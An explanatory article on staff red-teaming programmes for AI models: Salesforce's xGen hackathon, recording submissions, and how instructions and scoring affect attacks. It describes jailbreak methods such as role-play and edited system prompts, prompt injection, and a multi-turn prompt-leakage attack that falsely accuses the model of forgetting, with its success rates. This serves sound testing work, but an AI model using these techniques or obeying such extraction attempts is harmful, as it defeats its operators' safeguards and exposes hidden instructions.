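# Using employees to write adversarial prompts for testing AI models

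## What a staff red-teaming programme is

In a staff red-teaming programme, an organisation asks employees from many departments, not only its security specialists, to write inputs meant to make an AI model fail. The organisers collect and check these inputs, then run a selection against the model, preferably before customers encounter the same failures. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of system that generates text in chatbots and coding assistants.

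The employees who take part keep their ordinary jobs in engineering, law, sales or elsewhere. Together they form a staff crowd, unlike a dedicated red team, whose members attack systems full time. Organisers normally recruit the crowd through an open call, which any employee, or anyone in a broad group of employees, may answer.

### The basic terms

Red teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail, with its owner's permission. Definitions vary in scope. Salesforce's *Red Teaming xGen Text-Generation Model for Safety*, an account of a staff hackathon at the business-software company, uses the term narrowly to mean writing prompts that get an inappropriate or unsafe response from a model. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) quotes a wider definition from a 2023 US executive order, which also covered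 unforeseen behaviour and the risk of misuse. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) goes further and says red teams should ask at the outset whether a problem needs AI at all. Staff programmes mostly do the narrow kind, in which someone writes prompts and someone reviews the responses.

An adversarial prompt is an input written to make a model produce output, or take an action, that the model's owner wants to prevent. It need not look hostile. Salesforce's *AI Red Teaming*, an overview of the company's testing, gives the example of a well-meaning user who asks a marketing assistant to describe the customers most likely to buy sneakers. The assistant replies with an age range and a gender when it should have used viewing and purchase histories. This is a failure because the owner does not want the product to sort customers by demographic guesswork. The same request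 is an adversarial prompt when a tester writes it to elicit that failure.

The assistant in this example is the target, meaning what the tester attacks. In other kinds of test the target is a person. The tester hands in a submission containing the full conversation, the model version and settings, and the tester's account of what happened. Without the version and settings, a reviewer who gets a different answer cannot tell whether the tester was mistaken or the model has changed. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI usually also asks for a category for each finding, a risk level on a set scale and an explanation of how the tester chose that level.

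The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the unwanted result. The number of successes and the number of attempts both depend on what testers choose to count. If testers hold 50 conversations of four prompts each, and ten of the conversations contain one unwanted result each, the rate is 20 per cent per conversation and 5 per cent per prompt.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a success. Salesforce let its hackathon participants decide and computed the success rate from their reports. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) used a judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's responses, and counted any score of 6 or more out of 10 as a success. They warn that a different judge could have given completely different rates. Some failures need no grading. One participant in *Summon a Demon and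 Bind it* (2023), an interview study of people who attack language models, instructed a model never to reveal a particular answer and then tried to extract it. The participant knew the answer and so could see at once whether the attack had worked.

### Where the practice came from

The "red" in red-teaming comes from war games, though accounts differ on which ones. Majumdar and his co-authors trace it to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) credits the US military with the term and says red stood for the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy in Cold War exercises.

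The method entered computer security in the 1980s, when, according to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency had teams probe classified systems. In the 1990s, hired groups of specialists, then known as tiger teams, did similar work. Security testers attack people as well as machines, for instance with a fake email that tempts an employee to hand over a password. Many employers now routinely send staff harmless imitations of fraudulent messages to measure or train their responses, a practice called simulated phishing.

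Staff red-teaming also grew out of product testing. Software companies have long had their own employees use a product before customers do and report what breaks. Salesforce drew on this practice when it advertised its hackathon in an internal channel for employee product testing. Social media platforms also relied first on their own engineers and other employees to judge harmful content. This left blind spots, and Gillespie and colleagues warn that AI companies may repeat them.

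The two lines came together with language models. OpenAI began bringing in outside testers for its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. A year later, at the hacker conference DEF CON, more than 2,000 volunteers, some with no programming knowledge, tried to get harmful content out of the largest language models. Salesforce gives that event as its example when it explains what it means by a hackathon for its employees.

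### Four sources of human attacks

Published classifications of red teaming have no obvious category for employees whose main job is something else. Ahmad and colleagues divide testers into internal teams, which they define as dedicated, and external teams. *Reality Check* (2025), a proposal for new ways of evaluating AI, lists expert, public and automated red teaming. An accountant who spends an afternoon attacking her employer's chatbot fits none of these categories. It is more useful to classify testers by who employs them and whether attacking is their job.

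A dedicated internal red team consists of employees whose job is to attack their employer's systems. They know attack techniques and can learn how the target works from the people who built it. They can also test versions that their employer will not show to outsiders for legal or intellectual property reasons. Ahmad and colleagues suggest also using them at the start of an external campaign, to help work out where the invited testers should look.

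Employees who take part know the company's products, customers and jargon. Their knowledge of how to attack models varies widely, and some of Salesforce's participants had never tried it. They reach the model through whatever tool the organisers build. At Salesforce, this was a chat window where they could also rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. Participants continue to receive their wages, and a few also win a prize.

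Invited outside experts bring knowledge that the company lacks, such as medicine, law or the politics of a region. OpenAI recruited more than 50 of them to test GPT-4 before its release in 2023. Ahmad and colleagues describe four levels of access for such testers: an early model with no safety measures, a version with some of them, a version with all of them, and the product that customers already use. Testing an early model shows what the system can do without restraints, but the failures it reveals may no longer occur by the time of release. Testing the finished product is more realistic, but customers have already encountered the flaws. Gillespie and colleagues report that companies tend to reward their expert partners with prestige, job opportunities or free use of the model instead of money. This does not apply to commercial testing firms, one of which Salesforce has hired.

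An open crowd is the loosest of the four. Its members may know nothing about the target beyond what appears on the screen, and they reach it through a contest page or an online task. Some are paid. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, enlisted several hundred untrained crowdworkers early on and told them to "make the AI behave badly". Others compete for prizes or volunteer. Sign-up figures can overstate participation. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest in September 2025 with 504 registrants, of whom 217 were active. About 98 per cent of the active players completed the introductory task and about 34 per cent completed the final one.

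Some exercises do not fit into a single group. In a US Defense Department pilot, for example, the testers came from the department's own health services, but an outside non-profit, Humane Intelligence, ran the event.

### From call to retest

A full programme has seven steps. Salesforce did not document all seven for either of its two staff exercises, so the sequence combines several organisers' practices.

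| Step | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Call | The owner's open questions about the model; a choice of version to expose | An invitation, with instructions, an interface and any prize |
| Submission | Employees' attempts on the target | Records of those attempts, with the contributors' own verdicts |
| Triage | All submissions | Valid submissions, with severity ratings and without duplicates |
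| Selection | Valid submissions | A smaller set of prompts that covers the failures of most concern |
| Test run | The chosen prompts and one stated model version | Responses, a verdict on each, and an attack success rate |
| Fix | Confirmed failures | A retrained model, new standing instructions or a changed guardrail |
| Retest | The changed model, the old prompts and some new ones | Evidence on whether the failures have gone, and questions for the next call |

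A guardrail is a filter or classifier around a model that blocks or changes inputs or outputs.

The sneaker request shows why the steps are separate. Suppose an employee in marketing submits it with the assistant's reply. At triage, a reviewer repeats the request, gets the same kind of answer, and finds that two colleagues have reported the same fault with running shoes. At selection, the reviewer keeps one version and perhaps adds a request about another product. In the test run, the reviewer sends the chosen prompts 40 times in total and finds a demographic guess in 14 of the replies, an attack success rate of 35 per cent. This is a firmer basis for a repair than one employee's report. The developers then change the model, and the rate falls to 5 per cent.

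That could still be a bad fix. If the assistant now refuses to describe any group of customers, the developers have replaced a biased answer with a false refusal, which means the model refuses a request it should have answered. Majumdar and colleagues say that, as part of red teaming, an organisation must verify that its repairs cause no new problems, and they regard red teaming without this follow-up as done for show. The useful prompts can then go into a regression set, a fixed collection that testers rerun on each new version of the model to see whether old failures return.

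One of Salesforce's main lessons is that the system for analysing results should be ready before employees start writing prompts, because model training moves too quickly for a slow analysis to keep up.

A company's specialists may also contribute to a repair by adding their own prompts to those from the wider staff. *Ethical Hacking Practices Prove Successful in Building Trusted AI Products*, by Cha, Lugo and Tan, describes an internal bug bounty, a scheme that rewards people for reporting flaws, on a Salesforce coding assistant. After employees sent in their reports, the company's responsible-AI team wrote more prompts for risks that the reports had not sufficiently covered. The paper says that new guardrails then reduced problematic outputs by 90 per cent, but it gives no counts behind the percentage and cites no outside check. It is also impossible to tell from the figure how much the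 employees' own prompts contributed.

### The published exercises and the evidence

Few organisations have publicly described a staff exercise. Salesforce ran its bug bounty in summer 2024 and reported it on the company's AI research blog that September. Its hackathon drew more than 100 employees over several weeks, though the organisers don't say when. The Defense Department announced its medical pilot in January 2025. The pilot had more than 200 participants and found more than 800 "potential vulnerabilities and biases", Defense One (2025) reported. The department had held an earlier crowdsourced exercise, with a cash bounty, in spring 2024, according to its announcement in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*.

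All of these figures come from the organisers, which is typical of the field. Gillespie and colleagues at Microsoft Research complain that the little the public knows about AI red teaming has come from the industry's own promotional material. Feffer and four co-authors assembled six case studies from public reports and news stories for *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), and they caution that industry teams do not disclose all their methods. An organiser's report is decent evidence of whom the organiser invited and what it recorded, but much weaker evidence that the programme made the model safer, because the organiser also chose the measure and decided whether to publish the result.

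Interviews can reveal what official accounts leave out, though their samples are small. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 practitioners in China, recruited through social networks and personal referrals. More than half had under a year's experience of red teaming, and only six worked on AI risks inside technology companies. The interviews in *Summon a Demon and Bind it* suggest that professionals look for ways in which a model fails, while hobbyists often want to make it obey. A group of employees may well include people with each motive, who would have different ideas of what makes a good submission.

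Experiments are scarcer, and so far they bear on staff crowds only indirectly. The user study in *PersonaTeaming* (2026) had 11 people rewrite prompts first by hand and then with software support, but all of them already evaluated AI systems for a living. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 38 manual exercises and 190 automated methods. Their list of the manual exercises sorts participants into experienced red teamers, domain experts, crowdworkers and the general public, and has no category for ordinary employees. They then used language models to generate 22,500 attacks to see how the wording of instructions affects success. They present these simulations as a reason to run studies with people, not as a substitute for them.

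## Recruiting staff and collecting their prompts

### The xGen hackathon

Salesforce has described one staff exercise in detail, from the invitation to the use of the results. The exercise tested a chat version of xGen, a family of language models from the company's research lab. Some xGen models are free for researchers to use, and others run inside Salesforce or in its products, including the coding assistant from the bug bounty. The lab organised the event with the office responsible for ethical use and the Offensive Security team. They wanted to test xGen on the work that Salesforce's customers do, because few of the exercises they had seen dealt with business software.

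Salesforce posted the call for participants in its internal channels for AI discussion, product testing and security experts. The organisers hoped that using several channels would bring in people with different life experiences. But all three attract people who already follow AI, try out products or work in security, so an employee in payroll who reads none of them might never have seen the call. More than 100 people took part, some in person in Palo Alto, California, and others in online sessions, which the organisers used to reach more regions of the world.

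Salesforce gives no breakdown of participants by job. The four people who won prizes for the number of their successful attacks were an AI researcher, two security engineers and a security product manager. The three who won for the most interesting attack were another AI researcher, an ethical-use policy manager and a communications lead. Seven people are too few to show who attacks best, but the only winners from outside AI and security won for the most interesting attack.

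The organisers suggested seven areas to attack but didn't limit participants to them. Two were business use, such as getting the model to reveal customer data, and general use, such as getting it to make false statements. Participants could also try to make the model insult Salesforce or another public company, contradict itself, write inefficient code, or do something in another language that it wouldn't do in English. The seventh area was prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into the text that a model reads so that it disobeys its owner. The list is broad enough to include inefficient code, which is hardly a safety problem, though a customer paying for a coding assistant would still consider it a fault.

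The chat window required no programming. Participants could edit the system prompt, write in any style or language, and clear the conversation to start again. The organisers encouraged both short and long inputs, as well as attacks spread over several messages. A live leaderboard counted the successes that participants claimed, which gave them a reason to count doubtful attempts as successes. The winning attacks used role-play and altered system prompts, on subjects ranging from election integrity to uses that Salesforce's policy forbids.

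The altered system prompts are harder to interpret than the role-play. Customers usually can't change a finished product's system prompt, so ordinary users may be unable to carry out some of these attacks. But xGen is a base for many products, and each product team writes its own system prompt, so a careless team could cause the same failure by accident.

Afterwards, the organisers invited all participants to explain their methods to one another. A product security engineer said he had applied his experience of finding flaws in traditional applications. Some beginners said the event had helped them learn about AI.

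### When it took place

Salesforce published an account of what it calls its first AI red-teaming hackathon on 23 October 2024, according to its blog index, but the index doesn't give the date of the event. A Salesforce overview from 3 September 2024 already lists hackathons among the tests that employees had joined, so the first one must have started by then.

The hackathon may have taken place considerably earlier. Salesforce says that it inspired new research into prompt leakage, an attack that makes a model reveal its hidden instructions or documents. Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions*, ran experiments on this attack at Salesforce in March 2024. Three of the six authors belonged to the hackathon's core team. If Salesforce means this research, employees were already attacking xGen by early 2024. This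 is only a guess based on the subject and the overlapping names, whereas the September limit follows from the company's own statements.

### What happened to the prompts

The hackathon produced thousands of prompts and responses, though Salesforce gives no exact number. The company says it used them in safety training for several xGen models and to improve its prompt-injection detector, which estimates how likely a user's input is to be an attack before the input reaches the model. Salesforce has not published the hackathon's attack success rate or a comparison of xGen before and after the training.

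According to Salesforce's *Automating the Adversary*, an article about the company's testing software, a few training rounds improved the detector's recall by 27 per cent and cut its false positive rate to a third of its earlier value. Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags.

It is unclear how much of this improvement came from employees' prompts. According to the article, the training used public and private datasets, which the team's software expanded with synthetic examples. Salesforce's *Prompt Injection Detection*, which describes how the company built the detector, lists open-source collections, synthetic data and prompts related to customer-management software. The hackathon prompts would fit into the last group, but neither article mentions the hackathon.

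### From spreadsheets to chat logs

In earlier Salesforce exercises, testers copied and pasted their prompts into a spreadsheet, which they found laborious and disliked. For the hackathon, the organisers therefore built a chat interface that automatically saved a session number, every prompt and response, and the participant's feedback.

Keeping complete logs also improved the evidence. People who write up an attack usually keep the messages that seemed to matter and leave out the failures. Suppose an employee tries 30 prompts and pastes only the three that worked into a spreadsheet. A complete log would also show the organisers the 27 prompts that the model resisted, so they would know that three attempts in 30 succeeded.

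The earlier messages may also be part of the attack. Agarwal and colleagues tested ten models in a question-answering application with hidden instructions and documents. Their first message contained an ordinary question and a request to print the hidden text. In the second, they wrongly accused the model of forgetting to do so and repeated the request. On average, the first message succeeded in 17.7 per cent of attempts and the second in 86.2 per cent.

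In a smaller comparison, they removed the attack from the first message and left the second unchanged. The average success rate was then 57.5 per cent, compared with 86.5 per cent for the full sequence. For OpenAI's GPT-4, the rate fell from 100 per cent to 46 per cent, so a tester who had saved only the final message would have given reviewers an attack that failed more than half the time. All ten models are now old, and current ones would give different rates. But a model's answer still depends on the earlier messages, so reviewers still need them.

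If a contributor copies only the start of a model's response, a failure can look like a refusal. Salesforce found it useful to look for what it calls circular refusals, in which the model declines or gives a mild warning and then answers anyway.

Chat logs fill up with greetings, abandoned attempts and idle questions that somebody has to sort. They also don't show what the person wanted. An employee who asks for a list of customers may be testing the model's privacy protections or may need the list. The interface should record the conversation automatically and have contributors enter only what the log can't capture, such as what they were trying to do.

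A chat window can also limit skilled testers. The winner of a DEF CON contest, writing for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes two ways to submit flaws. A web page was easier to use. A testing framework from the UK's AI Safety Institute took more effort to learn but could run tests automatically, which the winner considered a huge advantage. A company could offer its staff both, as long as both save the same information.

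### What a submission should record

Eight fields are enough for later reviewers to repeat an attack, judge it and compare it with others. The table lists the main failure caused by leaving out each field.

| Field | What to save | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | Every prompt and response in order, including refusals and restarts | Triage: the reviewer cannot repeat the attack |
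| Model version | The exact version and the date of the conversation | Retest: nobody can tell whether the repair or some other update changed the result |
| System prompt | The complete text, and whether the contributor edited it | Triage: the reviewer cannot judge whether an ordinary user could cause the failure |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, length limit and any other setting that affects the response | Test run: the new success rate may differ from the old one for reasons unrelated to the model |
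| Language | The language of each prompt and response | Selection: the organisers cannot see which languages they have missed |
| Intended harm | What the contributor wanted the model to do and why it would matter | Test run: a person or judge model has no clear rule for success |
| Claimed success | The contributor's verdict and the response that it refers to | Triage: reviewers cannot start with the likely failures or check the contributor's judgement |
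| Role and region | A broad job group and part of the world | Selection and the next call: the organisers cannot see whose ideas are missing |

Salesforce's account covers part of this list. The interface saved the conversation and the participant's verdict, and the later analysis compared attacks by language and by whether the participant had changed the system prompt. Salesforce doesn't say whether the logs included sampling settings or participants' jobs. Everyone attacked the same version of xGen, so a missing version number would have done little harm until someone tried the same prompts on a newer model a few months later.

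The public exercise at DEF CON in 2023 used eight models. According to the organisers' report, quoted by the technology news site OODA Loop, the saved outputs did not identify the vendor. Some vendors had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied more complete systems. Without vendor labels, an analyst cannot tell whether a failure came from a clever prompt or from a model with hardly any protection.

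The record should contain a date as well as the model's name, because the name alone may not be enough to identify the model. Agarwal and colleagues note that OpenAI changed the models behind its public names every quarter. They used the default sampling settings and ran each experiment twice because responses varied between runs. Temperature, one of these settings, controls how random the choice of each word is. An attack found at a high temperature may rarely work at a low one.

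Their experiments also show why the reviewer needs the exact system prompt. When they added an instruction to treat the hidden text as sensitive and refuse to reveal it, the second message's average success rate fell from 82.2 to 32 per cent on the commercial models but rose by 4.6 percentage points on the open-source models. A reviewer told only that "the usual safety instructions" were present would miss a difference of this size.

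Salesforce's own testing software also stores entire conversations with their labels and any technical errors. A staff programme should save errors too, or a reviewer may mistake a lost connection for a refusal.

### Anonymous participants

Role and region may also identify someone who wants to remain anonymous, particularly in a small office. Salesforce let participants hide their names and says that most of the "out-of-the-box attacks" came from people who did. This evidence doesn't support the conclusion that anonymity makes employees more inventive.

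Salesforce doesn't say how many participants were anonymous. Suppose that 70 of every 100 attacks were anonymous, and that 14 of these and six of the 30 named attacks were unconventional. Anonymous participants would then have produced 70 per cent of the unconventional attacks, but anonymity would have made no difference, because 20 per cent of the attacks in each group were unconventional.

Even if the proportions did differ, anonymity may not have caused the difference, because participants chose whether to give their names. Someone who already planned a strange or embarrassing attack had more reason to hide their identity, and experienced attackers may have valued privacy more than beginners did. The organisers also don't explain what they counted as "out-of-the-box", and they awarded the prizes for interesting attacks to people they could name.

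A company could test whether anonymity leads to more original prompts by randomly giving half of its participants anonymous accounts. Reviewers would rate each prompt's originality without knowing which account it came from. Anonymity is still worth offering to employees who would otherwise stay away, but until someone runs this test, organisers shouldn't expect it to produce better attacks.

### Events and standing channels

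A hackathon ends on a set date, but Salesforce says a bug bounty can either have a deadline or stay open permanently. The company recommends bounties for products already on sale, where they can catch harms testers missed before launch. Cha and colleagues describe an even simpler arrangement, in which Salesforce encourages employees to report AI faults they notice while trying out various products.

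A hackathon lets the organisers choose one model version, prepare an interface and have reviewers ready. Everyone attacks the same target during the same period, so the results are fairly easy to compare. It also gives beginners a reason to try and people to learn from. However, the results apply only to the version tested, so if developers replace the model a month later, the results won't cover faults that the replacement introduced. Employees who are on leave or have a deadline can also miss the hackathon, although running it for several weeks makes this less likely.

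A standing channel for reports is useful for catching faults that appear only in ordinary work. A salesperson might use an assistant for months before it invents a discount for a customer. She wouldn't think to test for this in a two-hour session, but she could report it the day it happened. The channel also stays open when the model changes.

A reporting channel's numbers are much harder to interpret than an event's, because people report failures and not the conversations in which nothing went wrong. If a company receives 40 reports in May and 60 in June, the model may have become worse, more employees may have used it, or a manager may have reminded them about the channel. An event with complete logs can supply the number of attempts, but a channel can do so only if the company records everyone's ordinary use, which employees may reasonably dislike.

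Collecting prompts from real work also makes it harder to keep customer data confidential. Salesforce's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) says that the company uses non-confidential data in its tests. Hackathon organisers can enforce this by supplying invented customers. But when an employee reports a fault from her daily work, the conversation may include a real customer's details. She would need a way to remove them without destroying the evidence of the fault. If she couldn't, a reviewer would need permission to see the original.

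Salesforce has not published figures that show whether its hackathon or its bug bounty finds more problems. It gives a rough number of participants and prompts for the hackathon, but Cha and colleagues give neither for the bug bounty. According to the filing, the company has invested more than $23 million in its bug bounty programme, but this figure does not separate employees from outsiders or AI faults from other security flaws. For a company starting out, an event before launch followed by a simple reporting channel seems the sensible combination. The channel would need a tested record format and some trained reviewers from its first day, and the event would provide both.

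### Other staff exercises

The same filing reports that Salesforce's teams had carried out 19 internal and two external red-teaming exercises on its AI by September 2024. It doesn't say how many of the 19 drew on a crowd of staff and how many were done by specialists. It credits testing before launch with a 35 per cent reduction in toxic, biased or unsafe outputs from a marketing feature. In work with a partner company, biased outputs in generated content fell from 69 to 4 per cent. The filing doesn't attribute these large improvements to prompts from ordinary employees or say how many outputs the testers examined.

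It also describes Employee Trust Testing, for which Salesforce recruited from its worldwide workforce. Participants invented detailed personas and used them in simulated everyday situations, looking for biased or inconsistent responses. Salesforce says it needed this method to find subtle biases that its traditional tests would miss. Unlike in its call for the hackathon, Salesforce sought the views of members of its Equality Groups, which are employee networks, as well as other staff. This should reach people who don't read the AI and security channels, but the company's descriptions don't show whether it did, because they don't include the number of participants, prompts or confirmed faults.

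The limited figures from the Defense Department's medical pilot work out to roughly four findings per participant, but they don't show how many of those findings would remain after triage.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), an outside review, gave Salesforce no credit for reporting on adversarial testing because the assessors had found no relevant evidence. The blog post about the hackathon had been online for ten months when the review appeared in August 2025. The assessors may have overlooked the post, or they may have decided that it didn't qualify as a report because it gave no success rates.

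## How instructions and scoring shape what staff submit

Employees in a red-teaming exercise use the instructions to work out what to look for and the prize rules to work out what will be rewarded. Organisers write both before seeing any submissions, so their guesses about the model's weaknesses partly determine which weaknesses employees report. The main evidence on instructions comes from Feffer and colleagues, who used AI models as attackers, so applying their results to employees is an inference.

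### Thirteen ways in which instructions differ

Before running their simulations, Feffer and colleagues compared the instructions from the 228 exercises and methods in their review. They found that the instructions varied along thirteen dimensions.

| Dimension | Range in practice |
|---|---|
| Subject | Any harmful behaviour, or a single field such as medicine |
| Length | One line to several hundred words |
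| Examples | None, a few suggested topics, or complete sample attacks |
| Definitions of harm | None, or several categories with criteria for each |
| Expertise | No requirement, or a professional licence |
| Target and access | A chat window, or direct access for software that attacks an AI agent |
| Permitted behaviour | A list of forbidden actions, or (for AI attackers) an order to ignore ethical limits |
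| Role | Writing prompts only, or also judging and reporting the responses |
| Evaluation | Marking a response as acceptable or not, or a numerical score that guides the next attempt |
| Report format | Free text, or a fixed form |
| Limits | Thirty minutes to two weeks, or a maximum number of attempts |
| Timing | Everyone together, or each person alone |
| Incentives | Fixed pay, prizes, or an appeal to contribute to AI safety |

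Instructions for people usually begin with the goal. They may suggest subjects and strategies, and they often list what participants must not do. In one exercise by Gray Swan, an AI security company, professional testers could try almost anything, but had to describe destructive attacks instead of carrying them out. Instructions for AI attackers more often assign the model a role, such as an expert red-teamer, and specify the format of its output.

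The review covers only what organisers published. Some withheld their instructions to prevent misuse, and others mentioned red teaming without describing the instructions. At in-person events, organisers may also have answered questions without reporting what they said. In a staff exercise run both in person and online, people in the room could easily hear explanations that online participants never get.

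Feffer and colleagues want organisers to publish their instructions alongside their results, or at least describe them along the thirteen dimensions. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a low attack success rate comes from a safe model or from instructions that led everyone to test the wrong things.

### The experiment with 45 sets of instructions

For the simulations, the researchers used five real instruction texts written for people. The texts came from Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute, and ranged from 73 to 373 words. A language model rewrote each text for three kinds of harm (to autonomy, to the body and to mental health) at three levels of specificity, producing 45 sets of instructions. For bodily harm, the broadest version named physical harm, the middle version named loss of life, and the narrowest added a request for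 instructions for making a particular poison.

The same small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, then read each set and wrote 100 attacks. These first attempts didn't work, so the researchers refined them with PAIR, an automated procedure that revises an attack in response to the target model's answers. They tried the attacks on five models, and 20,812 of the 22,500 attempts produced usable results.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
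|---|---|
| Specificity: broad / middle / narrow | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Length: short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Examples: with / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm: with / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

All four features had a statistically significant effect. Examples made the largest difference, raising the success rate by 7.3 percentage points. Medium-length instructions did worst. Long instructions had the highest raw success rate, but short ones did best after the analysis accounted for the other features, the target model, the kind of harm and the source text. The researchers suggest that short instructions left the attacker free to use what it already knew and long ones gave it enough material to build a pretext, while medium ones restricted it without helping much.

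The average for specificity combines opposite patterns. As the instructions became narrower, success fell from 19.2 to 15.3 per cent for autonomy and from 14.6 to 12.5 per cent for physical harm. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7 to 16 per cent at the middle level, then rose to 22.7 per cent at the narrowest. One target, GLM-5.2, gave harmful answers to 13.9 per cent of the attacks from broad instructions about physical harm, but to only about 5 per cent when the instructions named loss of life or a specific poison. The researchers attribute this to notorious subjects triggering refusals that vaguer ones avoid.

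However, the narrower instructions also changed the subject. Under autonomy, the middle level was copyright infringement and the narrowest was a request for a long passage from a particular novel. A model's protections against copying novels may have little to do with its protections against manipulating users, so the fall in success doesn't show the effect of specificity alone.

The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker still. Only the Anthropic and AI Security Institute texts contained examples, and only the Meta and AI Security Institute texts contained definitions. The rewriting kept these features, and nobody added examples to a text or removed them, so the comparison is between a few whole texts that also differ in tone, rules and purpose. Anthropic's text, for instance, asks people to be creative and to pose open questions on sensitive topics, which might raise the success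 rate even without the examples. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

The researchers also repeated the tests with a more capable, unnamed commercial model. When it was the only target, the length of the instructions no longer made a significant difference, though the other three features did. When it was the attacker, the effects of examples and definitions were no longer significant in the original analysis. They became significant after the researchers dropped the term that accounted for differences between the five source texts. The researchers dropped it because the analysis couldn't separate examples and definitions from the texts that contained them. But dropping the term doesn't separate them either, so the estimated effect of examples also includes the effect of whatever else the two texts have in common.

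The paper's broadest claim, that instructions matter nearly as much as the choice of target, is based on the five original targets, which had fairly similar defences. Among those five, a typical change in the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a change of target. With the commercial model added, the reported variation between targets works out to a factor of about 5.7. An organiser's choice between a lightly protected early version and a finished product is therefore likely to affect the results much more than the wording of the instructions.

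### From AI attackers to employees

Some of these results are more likely than others to apply to employees.

The finding about definitions is probably the least likely to apply to employees. The researchers suggest that a formal definition may cause a model to refuse on safety grounds, but an employee won't refuse to take part because the instructions define hate speech. Definitions also help people agree on what counts as a failure. If employees without definitions claim 40 successes and reviewers accept 20, while employees with definitions claim 30 and reviewers accept 25, the definitions have improved the exercise even though they lowered the number of claims. An experiment in which one judge model applies the same rule to every response can't detect this benefit.

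The length of instructions may also affect employees differently than it affects an AI attacker. The AI attacker processed the rewritten versions in full, including those of the longest original text, which was 373 words. An employee who is short of time may read only the first paragraph before starting to write.

The result for examples is more likely to hold for people, since beginners often learn by imitation. But the attack success rate doesn't show how many different failures the attacks found. Instructions that led to 100 versions of one successful attack would get a perfect score in this experiment, but the organisers of a staff exercise would learn of only one fault.

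### Templates for beginners

Imitation is even easier with a prompt template, a partly written attack that might supply a role and an excuse and leave the contributor to fill in the request. In their survey of earlier research, Ren and colleagues report that Dominique and co-authors found that templates added to non-expert outside participants' knowledge of red teaming and improved their performance. The summary supports offering templates to beginners, but it doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the improvement, so it can't be used to predict how much templates will help.

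Templates can help employees disguise a request the way an attacker would. A payroll clerk may know exactly which salary question the assistant should refuse, but not how to disguise it. However, 100 employees with the same five templates will mostly test the same five disguises, and an employee who would have invented a sixth may not bother. It seems better to offer templates to people who are stuck than to print them at the top of the instructions.

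Organisers can also misjudge how much detail to give. *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem among 15 IBM employees, including engineers, software developers and data scientists, all with experience of evaluating models. Participants wrote grading criteria rather than adversarial prompts, and a judge model used the criteria to grade summaries, emails and answers to questions about company policy. Each participant completed six tasks and could revise the criteria until satisfied.

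Many participants kept adding details until their criteria fitted only the text in front of them. One criterion required a summary of an article about a film costume auction to describe the dress and give its price and date. Other participants were too vague, leaving the judge model to decide what "inclusive" or "best" meant. Participants also interpreted the same word in incompatible ways. Some thought an inclusive office party invitation should mention every holiday, while others thought it should mention none. One participant checked whether the suggested gifts cost less than $40.

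Feffer and colleagues cite this study to support the idea that red-teaming instructions can be too narrow or too broad. The study's evidence doesn't go that far, because writing criteria for a judge is a different task from following instructions to attack a model. The study is more relevant to the people who write the instructions. An organiser who tests a draft on one product and one kind of failure may fit the wording to that case, just as the participants fitted their criteria to one article. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend showing people varied examples while they write. For a staff exercise, this could mean trying the draft on several products and asking people from different departments what they think it means.

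People can change even good criteria after seeing a judge model's assessment. Some participants changed the verdict they had expected after reading the model's explanation. If a staff exercise displays an automatic verdict next to each response, a contributor may similarly give up on a real failure because it was marked acceptable. The organisers could ask for the contributor's verdict before showing the automatic one.

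### Three scoring rules

Feffer and colleagues found that payments to human red-teamers ranged from $38 for a short session to $2,000 for experts, and that some organisers paid for performance. They didn't simulate incentives, which would mean little to an AI attacker. The comparison below is therefore based on reasoning about what each rule rewards, not on a trial.

For example, a sales manager and a lawyer might test the same assistant. The sales manager finds that it reveals one customer's contract price to another if the user pretends to be an employee. She submits ten rewordings of this attack, all of which work. The lawyer submits three different failures: the assistant invents a refund policy, insults a competitor and gives the wrong date for a contract. On a severity scale from 1 to 5, reviewers give the price leak a 5, the refund policy a 3 and the other two failures a 2 each. Nobody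 has reported any of the four before.

| Scoring rule | Sales manager | Lawyer | Winner |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Most successes | 10 | 3 | Sales manager |
| First report of a new failure | 1 | 3 | Lawyer |
| Severity of the worst failure | 5 | 3 | Sales manager |
| Severity added up over different failures | 5 | 7 | Lawyer |
| Severity added up over all submissions | 50 | 7 | Sales manager |

Counting successes is easy, and organisers can show the totals while the contest is still running, as Salesforce did with its leaderboard. But it also rewards employees more for rewording prompts that already work than for finding new failures. Suppose a rewording takes five minutes and works 80 per cent of the time, while a search for a new failure takes 40 minutes and succeeds half the time. An hour of rewording then earns 9.6 points on average, and an hour of searching earns 0.75. A contributor who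 wants to win has little reason to look for anything new. Reviewers can remove duplicates later, but employees will already have spent hours writing them.

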